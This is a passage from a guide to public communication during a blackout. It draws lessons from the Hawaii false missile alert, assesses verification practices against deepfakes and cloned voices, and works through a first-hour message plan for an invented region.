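The agency had been running a drill. The recording that started it included the word "exercise" three times but also the text of a real alert, and the employee at the controls believed the attack was real. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) testified for the FCC that no one else there did, and that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the mistake. The supervisor was out of the room because of a misunderstanding between shifts. Phone companies and most broadcasters relayed the alert within seconds, as the system was designed to work.

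The 38-minute delay had other causes. The agency's checklist had no procedure for correcting a false alert. NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*, from an American council on public-safety communications, describes how overloaded mobile networks prevented officials from reaching one another and how calls to the agency overwhelmed its small staff. A correction on social media after 13 minutes did not help people who had received the alert by phone and were sheltering without checking Twitter.

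The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* describes 38 minutes of confusion, fear and uncertainty, which is more careful than McGinnis's phrase "widespread panic". People who believed a message from their own government and took cover were not panicking in the strict sense.

Hawaii then began requiring two people to approve both tests and real missile alerts, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018). The FCC also recommended sending corrections over the same systems as the original alert. Both lessons matter more now that somebody could phone a duty officer using a governor's cloned voice. A second officer helps only if she checks the order independently instead of relying on her colleague's account of the call.

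### What provenance data can prove

Provenance data can use the same kind of signature. If a power company signs a video of its substation, a viewer's software can confirm that the file came from whoever holds the company's key and that nobody has changed it since.

A valid signature does not prove that the caption is right. It would not have corrected the false claims attached to the genuine refinery video from Biscay. Any recorded time and place are only as reliable as the device and person that supplied them, and someone could point a camera that signs its footage at a screen showing a fake.

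Missing provenance data is even weaker evidence about whether a picture is real, because screenshots and many apps strip the data and most genuine photographs never had it. A resident's real picture of a fallen power line may therefore have no provenance data, while a generated picture may have an accurate record of the AI tool that made it. The use of provenance data holds up if agencies sign their own files with it and don't treat unsigned pictures from the public as fake. During a blackout, the data will mostly help newsrooms and onlookers.

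### Radio, familiar people and call-backs

During an outage, radio keeps reaching people for much longer than mobile networks do, and listeners can choose a station they already know. A forger would need to break into the station, set up a transmitter or deceive the presenter. The easiest of these is now probably to call the presenter using a cloned voice, so radio remains reliable if stations verify callers.

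Calling back is the simplest way to confirm that a call came from the control room. The presenter hangs up and dials a number she had for the control room before the outage, ignoring any number the caller offers. The number displayed on her phone proves little, because it can be faked. Voice cloning doesn't affect this check, which depends on who answers at a known number rather than how the caller sounds. But phone lines may be jammed, as they were in Hawaii, so stations and control rooms should also have a dedicated line or a two-way radio. They should agree that the presenter won't broadcast a claim she can't confirm through one of these channels unless waiting would put someone in danger.

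Familiar people are also hard to impersonate face to face. According to the CDC manual, people in a crisis turn to local leaders they know, and may prefer a familiar source who is wrong to an unfamiliar expert. Residents will recognize their building's caretaker, but he may have got his information from a fake. The practice of relying on familiar people holds up, and officials can improve it by giving the caretaker a printed copy of the latest message.

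### Checks that have become weaker

Advice to look for strange hands, misspelled signs or odd shadows made sense when AI pictures often had them. Such flaws still help professional fact-checkers, but ordinary viewers miss many of the best fakes and wrongly reject some genuine clips. The advice also fails for old photographs with false captions and for plain text. In an outage it could do harm, because a genuine video compressed to send over a failing network may look fake. Viewers do better to ask whether anyone nearby can confirm the event.

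Verified badges were meant to show that an account belonged to the person or organization it named. Twitter, now X, began selling its check mark to subscribers in 2022, which made it much weaker evidence of identity. Even when a platform checks identity strictly, a badge shows only whose account it is, not whether its posts are true. The BBC and Sky News published the false explanation of the Iberian blackout, so a genuine badge would have given it more credibility. Hackers can also take over a real account. A badge can help people judge who is posting, but it isn't a reason to believe an instruction.

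Emergency services have also used social media posts to find damage before official reports arrive. The posts are still valuable as leads, since some come from people who need rescue. They are weaker proof of damage than before, because anyone can now make a picture of a particular bridge or substation in ruins, and detection software can't reliably tell real pictures from fake ones. The railway's response to the fake Lancaster bridge picture is a good model. It took a simple precaution first, then sent someone to look. A control room can also compare a post with its own alarms, or phone a shop across the road from the reported damage.

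### The verdicts

| Practice | Verdict | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Speak early and admit what is unknown | Holds | Aim for ten to fifteen minutes |
| Promise the next update | Holds | Name the channel as well as the time |
| Give one account across agencies | Holds if adapted | Each agency vouches only for its own service |
| Give specific instructions | Holds if adapted | Add a number, an expiry time and a place to check |
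| Don't withhold facts for fear of panic | Holds | Explain any necessary secrecy |
| Rumor-control page | Holds if adapted | Put the true fact first; publicize the address early |
| Prebunking | Holds if adapted | Warn of specific claims, not of fakes in general |
| Debunking | Holds if adapted | State the fact, often without the rumor |
| Watchful waiting | Holds if adapted | Don't wait on dangerous claims |
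| Official alerts | Holds if adapted | Authenticate all of them; require two independent approvals |
| Provenance data | Holds if adapted | Sign official files; don't reject unsigned ones |
| Radio | Holds if adapted | Verify callers before broadcasting |
| Familiar local people | Holds | Give them printed messages |
| Call-backs to known numbers | Holds | Arrange a backup line |
| Looking for visual flaws | Weakened | Ask who can confirm the event |
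| Relying on a verified badge | Weakened | Check the claim elsewhere |
| Treating posts as damage reports | Weakened | Use them as leads and inspect the site |

### A first hour

Suppose the power fails at 14:00 across Norland, an invented region, and nobody knows why. The emergency office has a prewritten message with blanks for the time and area. It also has a printed list of telephone numbers and two officers who can approve an alert.

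| Time | What officials do |
|---|---|
| 14:00 to 14:10 | Call the grid control room to confirm the area; two officers check and approve the first message |
| 14:10 | Send it by cell broadcast, read it on the radio and post it on one web page |
| 14:10 to 14:30 | Call the water company, hospitals and police on listed numbers |
| 14:30 | Give the second message on the radio |
| 14:30 to 15:00 | Check damage reports and answer dangerous rumors |
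| 15:00 | Give the third message and start distributing printed copies |

The first message has to go out while most phone masts still have battery power:

"Norland Civil Protection, message 1, 14:10. Power failed across Norland at 14:00. We do not know the cause or when power will return. Do not use elevators. Treat dark traffic lights as stop signs. Keep generators outdoors. Call 112 only for emergencies. Next update at 14:30 on Radio Norland, 98.5 FM, even if we have no news."

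This message is about 330 characters long, within the 360-character limit for American phone alerts. It includes all five of Sutton's elements, and it leaves out the water supply because nobody has yet heard from the water company.

By 14:30 the office has more to report, and it should answer the question about an attack directly. If the police and the grid operator have confirmed each point, the presenter could read:

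"This is message 2 from Norland Civil Protection, at 14:30. It replaces message 1. The power is still out and we don't know the cause. The grid operator and the police are looking for signs of an attack and have found none so far, but they have not ruled one out. The operator has not said when the power will return, so any time you have heard is a guess. The water company reports normal pressure. Above the sixth floor, taps may run dry because the pumps need electricity, so fill a few bottles now. The earlier safety advice still applies. The next update is at 15:00 on this station."

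The sentence about restoration times is a small prebunk. It prepares listeners for a false prediction without repeating one.

At 14:38 a man who sounds like the grid's chief engineer telephones Radio Norland and warns that the outage will last a week. The presenter calls the control room on the printed number and learns that nobody there made the call. She need not mention the recording if it has not spread, but if listeners are already asking about it, the 15:00 message should explicitly reject it, because families may be about to buy a week's fuel.

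Suppose a picture of a fire at the Mill Road substation appears at 14:45. The control room's alarms don't show a fire, but some sensors have lost power. The office sends the nearest crew and broadcasts a limited warning: "We have an unconfirmed report of fire at the Mill Road substation. Stay well away while a crew checks. We will report what they find at 15:00." If the picture is fake, the warning will have made a few people take a longer route home.

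The third message begins with what has changed since 14:30, so that people who heard the second message can tell whether this one contradicts it. It reports what the crew found at Mill Road, even if there was no fire. The office sends a second phone alert only if people need to do something new, because too many alerts lead some people to switch them off.

Because some masts may fail within another hour, staff take printed copies of the third message to pharmacies, fire stations, food shops and the caretakers of large apartment buildings. Each copy has the time of the next update at the top and space below to write that update in by hand.
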